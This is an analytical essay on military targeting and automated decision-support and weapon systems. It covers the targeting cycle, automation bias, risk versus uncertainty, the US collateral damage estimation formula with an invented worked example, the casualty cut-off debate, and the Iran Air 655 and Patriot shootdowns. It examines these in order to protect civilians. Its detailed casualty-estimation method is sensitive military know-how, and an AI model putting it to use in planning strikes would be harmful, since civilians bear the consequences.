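# Moral reasoning and reflexivity in automated weapons and military decision-support systems

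## Targeting, moral judgement, and the difference between risk and uncertainty

Armed forces use software to search for targets, rank them and, in some weapons, attack them. Most of this software only sorts drone footage, intercepted calls and satellite images, and gives an officer a name or a set of coordinates. The officer then approves or refuses a strike. People are legally responsible for that decision. Soldiers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether those people still do the moral thinking that responsibility presupposes. So do researchers in science and technology studies, the field that examines how people make scientific and technical systems and what social assumptions they build into them.

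To follow the dispute, readers need to know roughly how a military staff selects targets and what the law requires of it. They also need the distinction economists draw between risk, where someone knows the odds of harm, and uncertainty, where no one does.

### The targeting cycle

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US military's joint doctrine manual for targeting, describes a cycle of six phases. Staffs may work on several phases at once or return to an earlier one.

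The commander begins by setting the aim of the operation, the kinds of target that matter most and who may approve targets. The aim is a human choice, and every later step depends on it. Software can simulate how an adversary might respond to different plans, although *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) found few details of such uses.

The second stage is target development, where software can contribute a great deal. Analysts study the adversary as a set of systems, such as an air-defence network or an insurgency with its leaders and financiers. They open an electronic folder on each possible target and place the more promising targets on a candidate list. Programs can detect vehicles in imagery, rank candidates by priority, or predict from a person's contacts whether he belongs to an armed group and how senior he is. People then decide whether a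 candidate qualifies. A board checks it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when troops may use force.

The commander may also ask intelligence agencies to vet a target, which means taking a second look at it when the danger of misidentification is high or civilians may use the same site. *JP 3-60* says vetting should clarify "both the risk and uncertainty" attached to a target, so the doctrine treats the two as distinct. Vetting is optional, though, and the agencies' answer does not restrict the commander's authority to attack.

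In the third phase, specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians. This is the most mathematical part of the cycle. Models calculate a probability of damage from the target's size and hardness and the weapon's angle of fall. *JP 3-60* warns against assuming that an estimate for one set of circumstances holds in another. It also forbids staffs to rely on a numerical process alone when deciding on a strike that might kill civilians. In the fourth phase, the commander approves, rejects or amends the prioritised target list, and the staff assigns forces to it. Units plan and carry out the attacks in the fifth phase. In the sixth, analysts assess the results, using software that can compare images from before and after the attacks, and commanders decide whether to strike again.

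Many targets appear during an operation, when there is no time for weeks of study. For these, the doctrine has a faster sequence within the fifth phase: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Sensors detect something of interest, and analysts confirm what and where it is and keep it under observation. Someone then checks the legal restrictions, chooses a weapon and decides whether to attack. After the attack, there is an initial assessment of the result. If one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, several of these steps can happen almost simultaneously, with much less coordination and a shorter approval process.

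*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional web story by Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war, depicts a compressed decision of this kind. An army is watching a disused community centre in an enemy town. A phone enters the area and sends a text, which software translates as "launching soon". The duty translator is away. The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man, Christo. A model that rates residents from one to ten on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force gives him a seven, the cut-off for membership. The evidence includes a few social media posts, six calls to enemy soldiers in two weeks, and three trips near a base. The analyst has three minutes to review it, skips part of it, and confirms the rating.

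The story is a warning from critics of the technology, and it is not evidence of how often anything like this happens. It is useful because readers can examine each part of the decision.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Christo's score comes from a decision-support system, which is software that gathers, sorts or ranks information, or proposes targets or plans, for a person who decides. Such systems are much older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. For example, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed is a decision-support system, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large collections of data, and even specialists often struggle to trace how they get from input to output. Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the usual name but are wary of the word "support", because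 it implies that the software strengthens the person's role when it may well weaken it.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, uses a similar working definition in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). It notes that its definition already covers a limited number of weapons in service, including systems that defend ships or buildings by shooting down incoming missiles and rockets, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears.

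On paper, then, the difference is that a person stands between the selection and the attack. Military writers describe that person's position in relation to a loop, as *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) sets out. A person in the loop has to authorise each use of force. A person on the loop supervises a system that can fire by itself, and may have only a short time to veto an attack. When people are off the loop, nobody is involved once the system is running.

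Decision support is hard to distinguish from an automated weapon when the person in the loop only approves what the system proposes. Imagine two weapons with the same camera and recognition software. One fires when the software finds a match. The other shows the match to an officer and fires only if the officer presses a button. The officer sees only what the software has picked out, has ten seconds to decide, and has pressed the button every time this month. The second weapon is by definition decision support, yet it would be hard to find a strike that turned out differently because the officer was there. Bode argues that a person at the end of the process may lend it only a nominal appearance of control, and that focusing on that last moment draws attention away from earlier stages, such as data preparation. The ICRC leaves open at what point people have "effectively, or functionally" delegated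 a decision to a machine.

A quick approval can still rest on careful human judgement. If analysts, lawyers and a validation board have spent weeks on a target list, a commander who signs it in five minutes is relying on their judgement. An officer who signs just as quickly on the strength of a model's output may not be relying on any human judgement. We therefore learn little from the time spent on the last step until we know who examined the evidence earlier and whether they could have stopped the strike. Proposals for "meaningful human control" are attempts to turn that concern into a rule.

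People can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. It leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong output (an analyst confirms a false match), and errors of omission, when someone misses a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output even though it is right, or more reliable than one's own judgement. This can also kill people, for example when an officer ignores a correct warning that there are civilians in a building.

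### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Whoever approves an attack has legal duties that a ranking of targets does not fulfil. Under *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, calling something a "target" does not mean that forces may lawfully attack it. A legal assessment must come first. It mainly covers three duties, which the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out in detail.

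Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. Whether an object is one depends on what it contributes to the enemy's military action, while people may be targeted if they are combatants or civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Christo's score does not quite establish whether he is either, because it rates his likeness to members of the opposing army. A soldier's brother, or the man who sells the garrison its bread, will also phone soldiers and travel past their base.

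The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose a weapon and time of attack that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts change. In the story, waiting for the translator would have been a precaution. Whether waiting was feasible depends on how real the emergency was, and the translation was the evidence for the emergency.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Suppose that bombing a bridge would delay an armoured column for two days and would probably kill four people who live beside the bridge. Collateral damage estimation, which NATO defines as an approximation of the potential inadvertent casualties and damage, can produce the estimate of four deaths. Another model might produce the estimate of two days. But there is no fixed rate for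 weighing days of delay against lives. People can still compare things that share no unit, and some cases are easy. Flattening a full apartment block to kill one sentry is excessive on any reasonable view. In less clear cases, where most of the argument happens, the commander has to make a judgement and be able to defend it.

An army can shorten the process by fixing a number in advance, such as the maximum number of civilian deaths allowed for a target of a given rank. This makes decisions faster and more uniform, and it may restrain a reckless officer. But the limit reflects somebody's earlier judgement about a whole class of targets, and an officer who merely applies it may never judge the particular case of these four people and this bridge.

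### Moral deliberation and reflexivity

Moral deliberation here means noticing what matters morally in a situation, weighing it, and reaching a decision one can answer for. Reflexivity is the narrower practice of examining the assumptions and categories behind one's own judgement, including those built into one's tools.

Two analysts might receive the same alert about the same man. The first asks whether he is on the list and carefully compares the face, phone and address, because a mistake at this point kills a stranger. The second makes the same checks but also asks how the list was made. This includes asking whom the developers counted as members of the enemy force when they chose the model's training examples, and whether cooks and payroll clerks count. The second analyst also asks why the cut-off is seven and what happens to the score of someone who has borrowed a cousin's phone.

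The first analyst may well be deliberating. She might notice that the man is carrying a child and recommend waiting. But she cannot catch a mistake in the list itself, because every check she makes assumes the list is correct. Such mistakes originate with people. Bode points out that the design of these systems reflects value-laden choices by the people who programmed them, and that even systems that learn from data depend on people repeatedly labelling that data.

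Reflexivity takes time, and nobody can reopen the definition of a combatant during a three-minute review. An analyst who tried to do so at every alert would be useless, and might leave her own side exposed to an attack that the alert had correctly predicted. This limits what anyone can ask of the analyst at the screen. The people who buy and test the system, the lawyers who review it and the commander who sets the cut-off do have the time, and unless one of them asks the second analyst's questions, nobody will.

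### Four kinds of not-knowing

Many of those questions concern what the people involved do not know, and the standard vocabulary for that begins with the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with a fair die, or from records, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others, where people cannot know this distribution. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the loss becomes an ordinary cost of the business. A maker who wonders whether customers will like a new wine has only an opinion, because there is no comparable rate to rely on.

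A statistic about a group does not give the probability for one member of it. Records of fires support insurance, but *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* denies that anyone would confidently put a "real" figure on the chance that a particular building will burn on a particular day. A scoring model likewise groups Christo with people whose contacts and movements resemble his. The army has a statistic about that group only if somebody has checked what share of the people who scored seven, in this town and this war, proved to be fighters. Otherwise, the seven is an opinion expressed as a number. Knight observed that people express their opinions as odds anyway, and then feel about them as they would about any other probability.

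Bayesian decision theorists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. In their view, a probability is a degree of belief, a person can hold one about any event, and a rational person acts on it. Knight partly agreed, conceding that whether the odds are measurable makes no practical difference to someone who faces a single decision in isolation. But an army that uses a scoring model makes thousands of such decisions, so it matters a great deal whether the error rate is one in ten or one in three, and whether anybody knows which. An insurer can pay for one fire out of many premiums, but for an army, correct strikes elsewhere do not make up for killing someone by mistake.

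Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, drew further distinctions in *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992) and restated them in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (2019). Wynne was writing about the regulation of chemicals and other technologies, but his distinctions also apply fairly well to targeting.

For Wynne, risk is a known probability multiplied by a known consequence. The chance that a guided bomb lands more than ten metres from its aimpoint is a risk if the manufacturer has dropped enough of these bombs in tests under similar conditions.

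Under uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but do not know the odds. A planner may realise that the house next to the target could be empty tonight, or hold a family or forty wedding guests, but have no records for estimating how likely each is.

Ignorance is more severe than uncertainty because people do not know some of the possible outcomes and so cannot ask the right questions. Suppose a warehouse holds chlorine for the town's water supply, and a strike would send gas down the street. If no one on the staff has thought of chemicals, the estimate will leave them out, with no sign that anything is missing.

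Indeterminacy is the hardest of the four to grasp. The world is too complex and changeable for the model to treat as fixed, and people forget that their knowledge held only under limited conditions. A model may have learned that fighters change their phones every week. Then civilians hear that the army tracks phones, and they start changing theirs. The old pattern was real, but it depended on behaviour that has since changed, partly because of the model, so more data from last year will not correct the error.

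Wynne adds ambiguity, which concerns what an issue means to the people it affects. For example, sensor data will not settle whether a policeman on an armed group's payroll is one of its "members".

Wynne complains that institutions reduce all of these to risk. When they admit to uncertainty, they treat it as a gap that more research of the same kind will soon close. One of Wynne's examples is the hole in the ozone layer, which Joseph Farman and colleagues reported in 1985. In Wynne's account, NASA had missed it in its own, more precise satellite data because its programmers had assumed that changes so large must be errors and had set a filter to remove them. The assumption was sensible when they made it, but it caused the automated system to screen out the readings that would have shown them they were wrong.

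Ignorance can't be measured, but Wynne thinks people can tell where there is likely to be more of it, such as when commercial pressure rushes an immature technology into use. The same seems true when an army rushes a new model into an unfamiliar war.

The score of seven on the analyst's screen measures risk at best, and only if someone has tested the model. It doesn't account for whether Christo himself was holding the phone, what the developers never thought to ask, or whether the town still behaves as it did when they collected the data. It is also less firm than it looks. STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* makes the general point that simple probabilities can vary widely under different assumptions, which gives interested parties a reason to choose the assumptions that suit them. If the army had set its cut-off at eight, it would have counted Christo as a civilian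 on the same evidence.

Doing without numbers would not solve this problem. An experienced officer's hunch about Christo would have the same gaps, and it would give critics no cut-off to dispute and inspectors no error rate to measure. A review of any particular system should examine which kinds of ignorance its numerical output hides, and whether anyone in the targeting cycle can bring them back into consideration.

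## Estimating civilian deaths before a strike: the US collateral damage method

US targeting staffs quantified expected civilian harm well before they used machine learning. Their standard procedure appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction the Pentagon released under the Freedom of Information Act. The version that replaced it is classified, so some details may have changed. An analyst can follow the procedure by hand using a set of tables, although software now does much of the work.

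### How an analyst reaches a number

The analyst first confirms that somebody has positively identified the target and that it is a valid military one. Without both, the process stops.

The analyst next draws a circle around the target, using the hazard radius that engineers have worked out for the weapon. The radius includes an allowance for bombs that land off their aimpoint and for errors in the target's mapped position. Outside the circle, a person standing on open ground in a summer-weight military uniform has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. The analyst then looks inside the circle for anything civilians use, such as homes, schools and wells.

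The method has five levels. At level one, the circle is big enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. If it contains nothing civilian, the analyst records a "low" estimate and planners may use any of those weapons. Otherwise the analyst moves to level two, which assumes a guided weapon, and then to level three, which uses the radius of a particular warhead. A fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground or inside the target makes the circle smaller. Level four covers blast damage to neighbouring buildings and assumes that civilians are indoors. Each level limits the crew to a narrower choice of weapon and fuze, which protects civilians but makes the attack somewhat more likely to fail.

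Analysts estimate casualties only at level five, so a strike that gets a low result earlier never receives an estimate. Some targets, such as a factory that serves both the army and civilians, go to level five regardless of the result from the circles.

For level five, the analyst uses a table of population densities. It lists kinds of building, such as apartments, schools and warehouses, with the number of people per 1,000 square feet by day, by night and during special events. Regional commands fill in the figures for their own areas, and a commander with better local information can replace them. The calculation is then:

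casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor, either 1.0 or 0.25, is the estimated share of those people whom the strike would harm. For a guided bomb, it is 1.0 for people outdoors and for people in any building that reaches into the inner half of the hazard radius. It is 0.25 for people in a building that touches only the outer half.

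### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Planners want to bomb a command post near a four-storey apartment block. The aimpoint is 40 feet from the block's nearest wall, and the bomb has a hazard radius of 60 feet. A quarter of the block's 20,000 square feet of floor lies inside the circle drawn by that radius. The table gives four people per 1,000 square feet by day and twelve by night, so the affected part of the block holds about 20 people by day and 60 by night. Since the nearest wall is in the outer half of the circle, the factor is 0.25.

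| Case | Affected floor area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft | Casualty factor | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 5,000 | 4 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Night | 5,000 | 12 | 0.25 | 15 |
| Day, with twice as many people in the block | 5,000 | 8 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Day, with the aimpoint 11 feet nearer the block | 9,000 | 4 | 1.0 | 36 |

In the third row, families from a district under shelling have moved in with relatives. This doubles both the density and the estimate, although the building may look the same from the air.

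An error in distance can distort the estimate more. If the aimpoint is 11 feet nearer the block, the circle covers about 45 percent of the floor area and the nearest wall falls in the inner half. The factor rises from 0.25 to 1.0, and the estimate rises from 5 to 36. This sensitivity makes the estimate less reliable, but it is also a good reason to calculate it. A planner who had chosen the nearer aimpoint would learn that moving it 11 feet farther away could spare about 30 people, and the Joint Chiefs list moving the aimpoint as one way to reduce harm.

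The worksheet has room for one figure for each time of day, with no range. An estimate of five therefore looks the same whether a drone has watched the block for a week or the density comes from an old census. In Wynne's terms, the single figure presents tonight's population as a risk when it may be an uncertainty. The analyst is supposed to correct that impression by telling the commander what assumptions lie behind the estimate, and the briefing is the only place to do so.

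The number is also an estimate of "casualties", which normally means the wounded as well as the dead, but people who debate the method often treat it as an estimate of deaths.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs themselves list the method's main omissions. It does not count people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and drivers passing the target. It assumes that weapons work as designed. It does not account for secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off ammunition stored in the target. Tank guns and many aircraft cannon are exempt from the method.

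The method accounts for some long-term harms but not others. The analyst has to look for places that could release toxic or radioactive material, such as refineries, fertiliser plants and paper mills, and for the danger of floods and uncontrollable fires. Specialist agencies then estimate the casualties. A checklist like this prompts staff to ask about some hazards they might otherwise miss. It might have helped those who bombed the chlorine warehouse in the earlier example, though it might also have failed if their records listed the building simply as a warehouse. The worksheet has no line for patients who die a month later because a strike cut off a hospital's electricity.

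These omissions lower the estimate, but other features raise it. For example, the table uses maximum densities for ordinary activities, and analysts round the final figure up. The Joint Chiefs tell staffs never to present the estimate as a precise count. They call it conservative, but nobody can tell from the formula alone which effect is stronger in a particular war.

Their most important caveat, given in a footnote, is that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target. The level-five formula cannot detect this mistake because it assumes the target is correct and counts only the people nearby. In Airwars' story about Christo, even a perfect estimate would have counted his neighbours but not him.

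### The casualty cut-off value

For years, the US military used the non-combatant casualty cut-off value to determine who could approve a strike, based on its estimated civilian casualties. Adams (2017), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, defines the value as the maximum number of possible civilian and non-combatant casualties per strike that a decision-maker has the authority to approve. Staying within that limit therefore does not make a strike lawful.

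If the cut-off in the apartment example were five, the commander could approve the attack by day but not by night, and the analyst would add "Day attack only" to the estimate. If displaced families raised the daytime figure to ten, the commander could not approve the attack at either time. Under the 2015 instruction, the decision would go to the secretary of defense or the president, unless they had delegated it.

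The history of the cut-off comes largely from a 2021 interview with Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer, in the trade newspaper Defense Daily. On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, Gersten was running the cell that operated Predator drones. By his account, the crew had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and a general wanted to strike. A military lawyer in Florida stopped him because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards, and Omar drove away. On this account, the regional command held a conference a few months later to give commanders more freedom by setting numbers in advance, so that they could point to an agreed limit when lawyers questioned a strike.

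The limit was 30 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Under President Obama, it was zero for most targets for long periods, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. It also varied with the target. Gersten recalls a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. These limits roughly equated military advantage with a number of civilian lives, which the law does not do.

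When Gersten needed a higher limit during the later war against Islamic State, he telephoned General Lloyd Austin, sometimes in the middle of the night. Austin, he says, agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to use his own judgement. This suggests that the review was a formality, but Gersten may have called only when he had a strong case, perhaps because he was reluctant to wake a general for a weaker one.

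The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had been neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that the cut-off had forced commanders to discuss which civilian casualties were acceptable. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. That evidence is hard to interpret because the limits loosened during the battle for Mosul, and bombing a crowded city would probably have killed more civilians under any limit.

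David Deptula, a retired general, objected that a limit of zero expected civilian deaths went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. This is a serious argument against a limit of zero, but not against a limit of, say, ten. It also doesn't show that a faster campaign would have saved more civilians than it killed.

As of 2021, the Pentagon had not announced whether it would restore the cut-off or adopt an alternative without numbers, and there has been no public sign since then that it has restored it. Commanders may still set limits in the orders for a particular operation, but those orders are usually secret. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports, citing more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, that the Trump administration lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal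 force.

### Dorsey's argument that judgement gives way to arithmetic

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Dorsey (2025) treats the cut-off as a precedent for how AI may affect proportionality. Under the law, proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would decide in the circumstances of each case. The cut-off replaces some of that judgement with a benchmark, because a strike below the cut-off can go ahead without further review. Dorsey mentions reports that Israeli forces used similar limits in Gaza.

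Machine learning could extend this practice by using data on past strikes to estimate civilian harm for many targets quickly, and by presenting each figure as the best available answer. Dorsey expects commanders to anchor on these figures and adjust too little when new information arrives. Automation bias would make them less likely to notice errors. After years of following such recommendations, they might lose the ability to weigh civilian harm for themselves, a form of moral deskilling. Dorsey accepts that the same tools can sometimes protect civilians, but argues that using them risks reducing a legal and ethical judgement to a calculation.

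Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes a similar argument and calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI. It adds that an army that chooses a faster method cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

The 2015 instruction, which involves no machine learning, offers a little evidence for Dorsey's view. The Joint Chiefs sum up the method in five questions. The fifth asks whether the civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and whether the decision must go to a higher commander. When they explain level five, they quote only the part about the higher commander, though they restate the duty of proportionality on the same page. The worksheet leads the analyst to compare two numbers, and no step requires anyone to write down why the military advantage justifies the deaths.

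The psychological part of the argument has weaker support. Dorsey cites a paper on AI-assisted design as evidence of deskilling, but designers work under very different conditions from targeting staffs. Anchoring can also occur without a machine, since an officer who remembers a street as empty may hold to that impression as stubbornly as to a figure on a screen.

An impression also leaves nothing for other people to examine. Before 2001, Gersten says, proportionality was largely a judgement call, and sometimes the pilot or tank commander made it alone. With a worksheet, a lawyer who knows that displaced families have moved into the apartment block can challenge the figure of four people per 1,000 square feet. An investigator can later find out what the staff believed. If estimates for apartment blocks repeatedly prove too low, the command can correct its table. A commander who accepts an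 estimate of five deaths can still refuse the strike because the target isn't worth five lives.

This is a strong case for estimating harm explicitly but a weaker one for a cut-off, since people can check and dispute an estimate without a rule that lets strikes proceed below a certain number. Holewinski's point is the best defence of the cut-off, because people may not read an estimate they don't have to discuss.

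### Comparing estimates with actual deaths

The advantages of an explicit estimate depend on somebody checking it. A 2010 study for the Joint Staff called on the military to validate its estimation tools with real-world data. A follow-on study in 2018 repeated the call, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*. Defense Daily explained that correction could reduce both overestimates, which make commanders hold back for no reason, and underestimates, which lead to civilian deaths in strikes that looked acceptable.

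No public study seems to compare a large number of US estimates with deaths counted on the ground. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to measure the effect of one tool, because so many other things influence civilian casualties, including the adversary's conduct. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote both studies, strongly disagreed. He said analysts had observed differences between predicted and actual outcomes, but the newspaper gives no figures.

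Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the invasion of Iraq and later investigated strikes for the United Nations, said the military never checked expected deaths against actual deaths. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan conducted investigations on the ground until 2015. Garlasco also recalled that in 2003 he used census figures for Iraq that he was sure were very old. He saw little point in a cut-off for expected deaths when staffs compared it with estimates nobody could trust.

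The number of civilians a strike kills can differ greatly from what was expected. On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft bombed two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building in west Mosul, using a delayed fuze, a standard way of protecting people nearby. The bomb killed the snipers, but the Pentagon concluded that it also set off explosives Islamic State had planted. More than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating officer found that the general would have refused if he had known.

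The method's stated limitations largely explain why it failed to predict these deaths. It ignores secondary explosions, and it relies on typical population densities when nobody has watched a building. A more careful calculation with the same information would not have helped. The case doesn't favour unaided judgement either, because the general lacked the same information. Still, investigators chose this strike because it had gone terribly wrong, so it can't show how often estimates fail. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* complains more generally that critics concentrate on failures and neglect operations in which care succeeded. A fair test would need a sample of both, with the original estimate for each strike and an independent count of the victims. It would also need to separate errors in the estimate from cases in which the staff had identified the wrong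 target.

Even counts made after a strike are often disputed. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, all in three strikes in Yemen (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Airwars had estimated that the same campaign killed at least 258. The military made no site visits and interviewed no one for its assessments, and it was still examining 15 other incidents earlier in 2026. Tests of the pre-strike estimates could give different results depending on whether they used the Pentagon's figures or those of Airwars. Before it released its figures, the Pentagon had scrapped a records database and cut civilian-protection staff (Turse, *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026).

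## Two air-defence failures: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Air-defence crews are especially at risk of misidentifying targets because they may have only a minute or two to decide what a symbol on a radar screen represents. In 1988 the crew of a US Navy cruiser equipped with the Aegis system shot down an airliner, although the ship's computers held accurate data about its flight. In 2003 crews operating the US Army's Patriot system shot down aircraft after relying on incorrect classifications.

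### The USS Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an archive of American diplomats' recollections, places the fight in Iranian territorial waters. Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighter jets also used. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes destroyed it with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

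The fullest public evidence comes from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. The ship's Aegis system, which linked its radar to computers that tracked aircraft and guided missiles, kept a record on tape. The tapes contradict the report the ship sent later that day.

| | Aegis tapes, at launch | The ship's report |
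|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder reply | Mode III only | Included a military code, Mode II 1100 |
| Aircraft type | Not something Aegis could determine | F-14 fighter |

A transponder is a radio that answers queries with a code. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, while Mode II is for military aircraft. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code throughout, but the sailor identifying aircraft saw a Mode II code on a separate readout. Intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s, so he announced an F-14. The readout covered an area he had selected and did not follow the aircraft. He had left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and Fogarty concluded that the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

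The sailor had therefore probably attached a real signal to the wrong aircraft. A colleague then put the label "F-14" on the large screen the senior officers used. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, thought that entering the label in the system had made it an authoritative identification.

The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. Another sailor kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console should have shown it climbing. He may have confused its altitude with its distance from the ship, which was decreasing. A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that once he was convinced an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously made later information fit. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed on the reports without checking the console in front of him. He later said he had reacted to people he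 knew to be reliable.

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He deliberated during that time, but much of what his staff told him was false. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns jammed, and a sharp turn threw books and equipment to the floor. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but waited until it was about ten miles away, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. When an officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

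Two crew members on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, recalled judging the aircraft to be a regular passenger flight. Their captain also decided it was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. People could therefore interpret the aircraft's behaviour correctly at the time, although those on the Sides had less reason to fear it.

### Whether Aegis had identified the airliner

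*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents Iran Air 655 as an example of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that output. It cites *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which also says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. An article from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, gives the opposite account, in which Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter and the crew trusted it too much.

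The Department of Defense investigation supports neither version. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this was still a matter for human judgement. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Operators supplied both the first label, "unknown, assumed enemy", and the label "F-14".

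Aegis accurately recorded an aircraft that was climbing steadily and sending only a Mode III code, and the flight stayed inside a civilian air corridor. This made an airliner more likely but did not prove it, because Iranian military aircraft had also used Mode III and sometimes followed civilian routes. Crowe thought the sensors had given no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14. Fogarty put more weight on the data and concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone.

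The tapes also do not establish what Rogers saw, because investigators could not recover the display data from his position or from those of two senior officers beside him. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so an officer had to look at a smaller readout to check whether the aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended putting the vital data together on the large screen.

The crew acted against accurate measurements mainly because they believed one another. "Algorithm aversion" is therefore a poor description of their error, since Aegis had not produced an identification for them to reject, and there is little sign that they knew they were contradicting its data. An automatic weapon using the same measurements might not have fired, depending on how its designers had programmed it to treat an unidentified aircraft approaching the ship.

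The tapes did make it possible to correct the public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first said that the aircraft was diving and outside its usual corridor. Fogarty was investigating his own service and cleared everyone of negligence, which is a reason for caution about his conclusions on responsibility. His evidence on altitude and the transponder is more persuasive, because witnesses on the Sides corroborated it and it contradicted the navy's own crew.

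### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at a target that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because of the aircraft's flight path and because its transponder did not reply. The programmed criteria for such missiles were very broad, covering many types from around the world. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and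 based on the known threat from Iraq.

The transponder had probably lost power, a fault that might not have triggered a warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could have queried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

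The crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it. But the army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats and spent too little time on false alarms.

After this shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how that precaution failed. In his account, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready allowed it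 to fire. The interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The American think tank CNAS (2026) describes people as having been "in the loop" for both shootdowns. That fits the Tornado, because the Patriot crew chose to fire. With the F/A-18, a person gave the order that triggered the launch but did not intend to launch anything. That order would still have satisfied a rule requiring human action before an attack.

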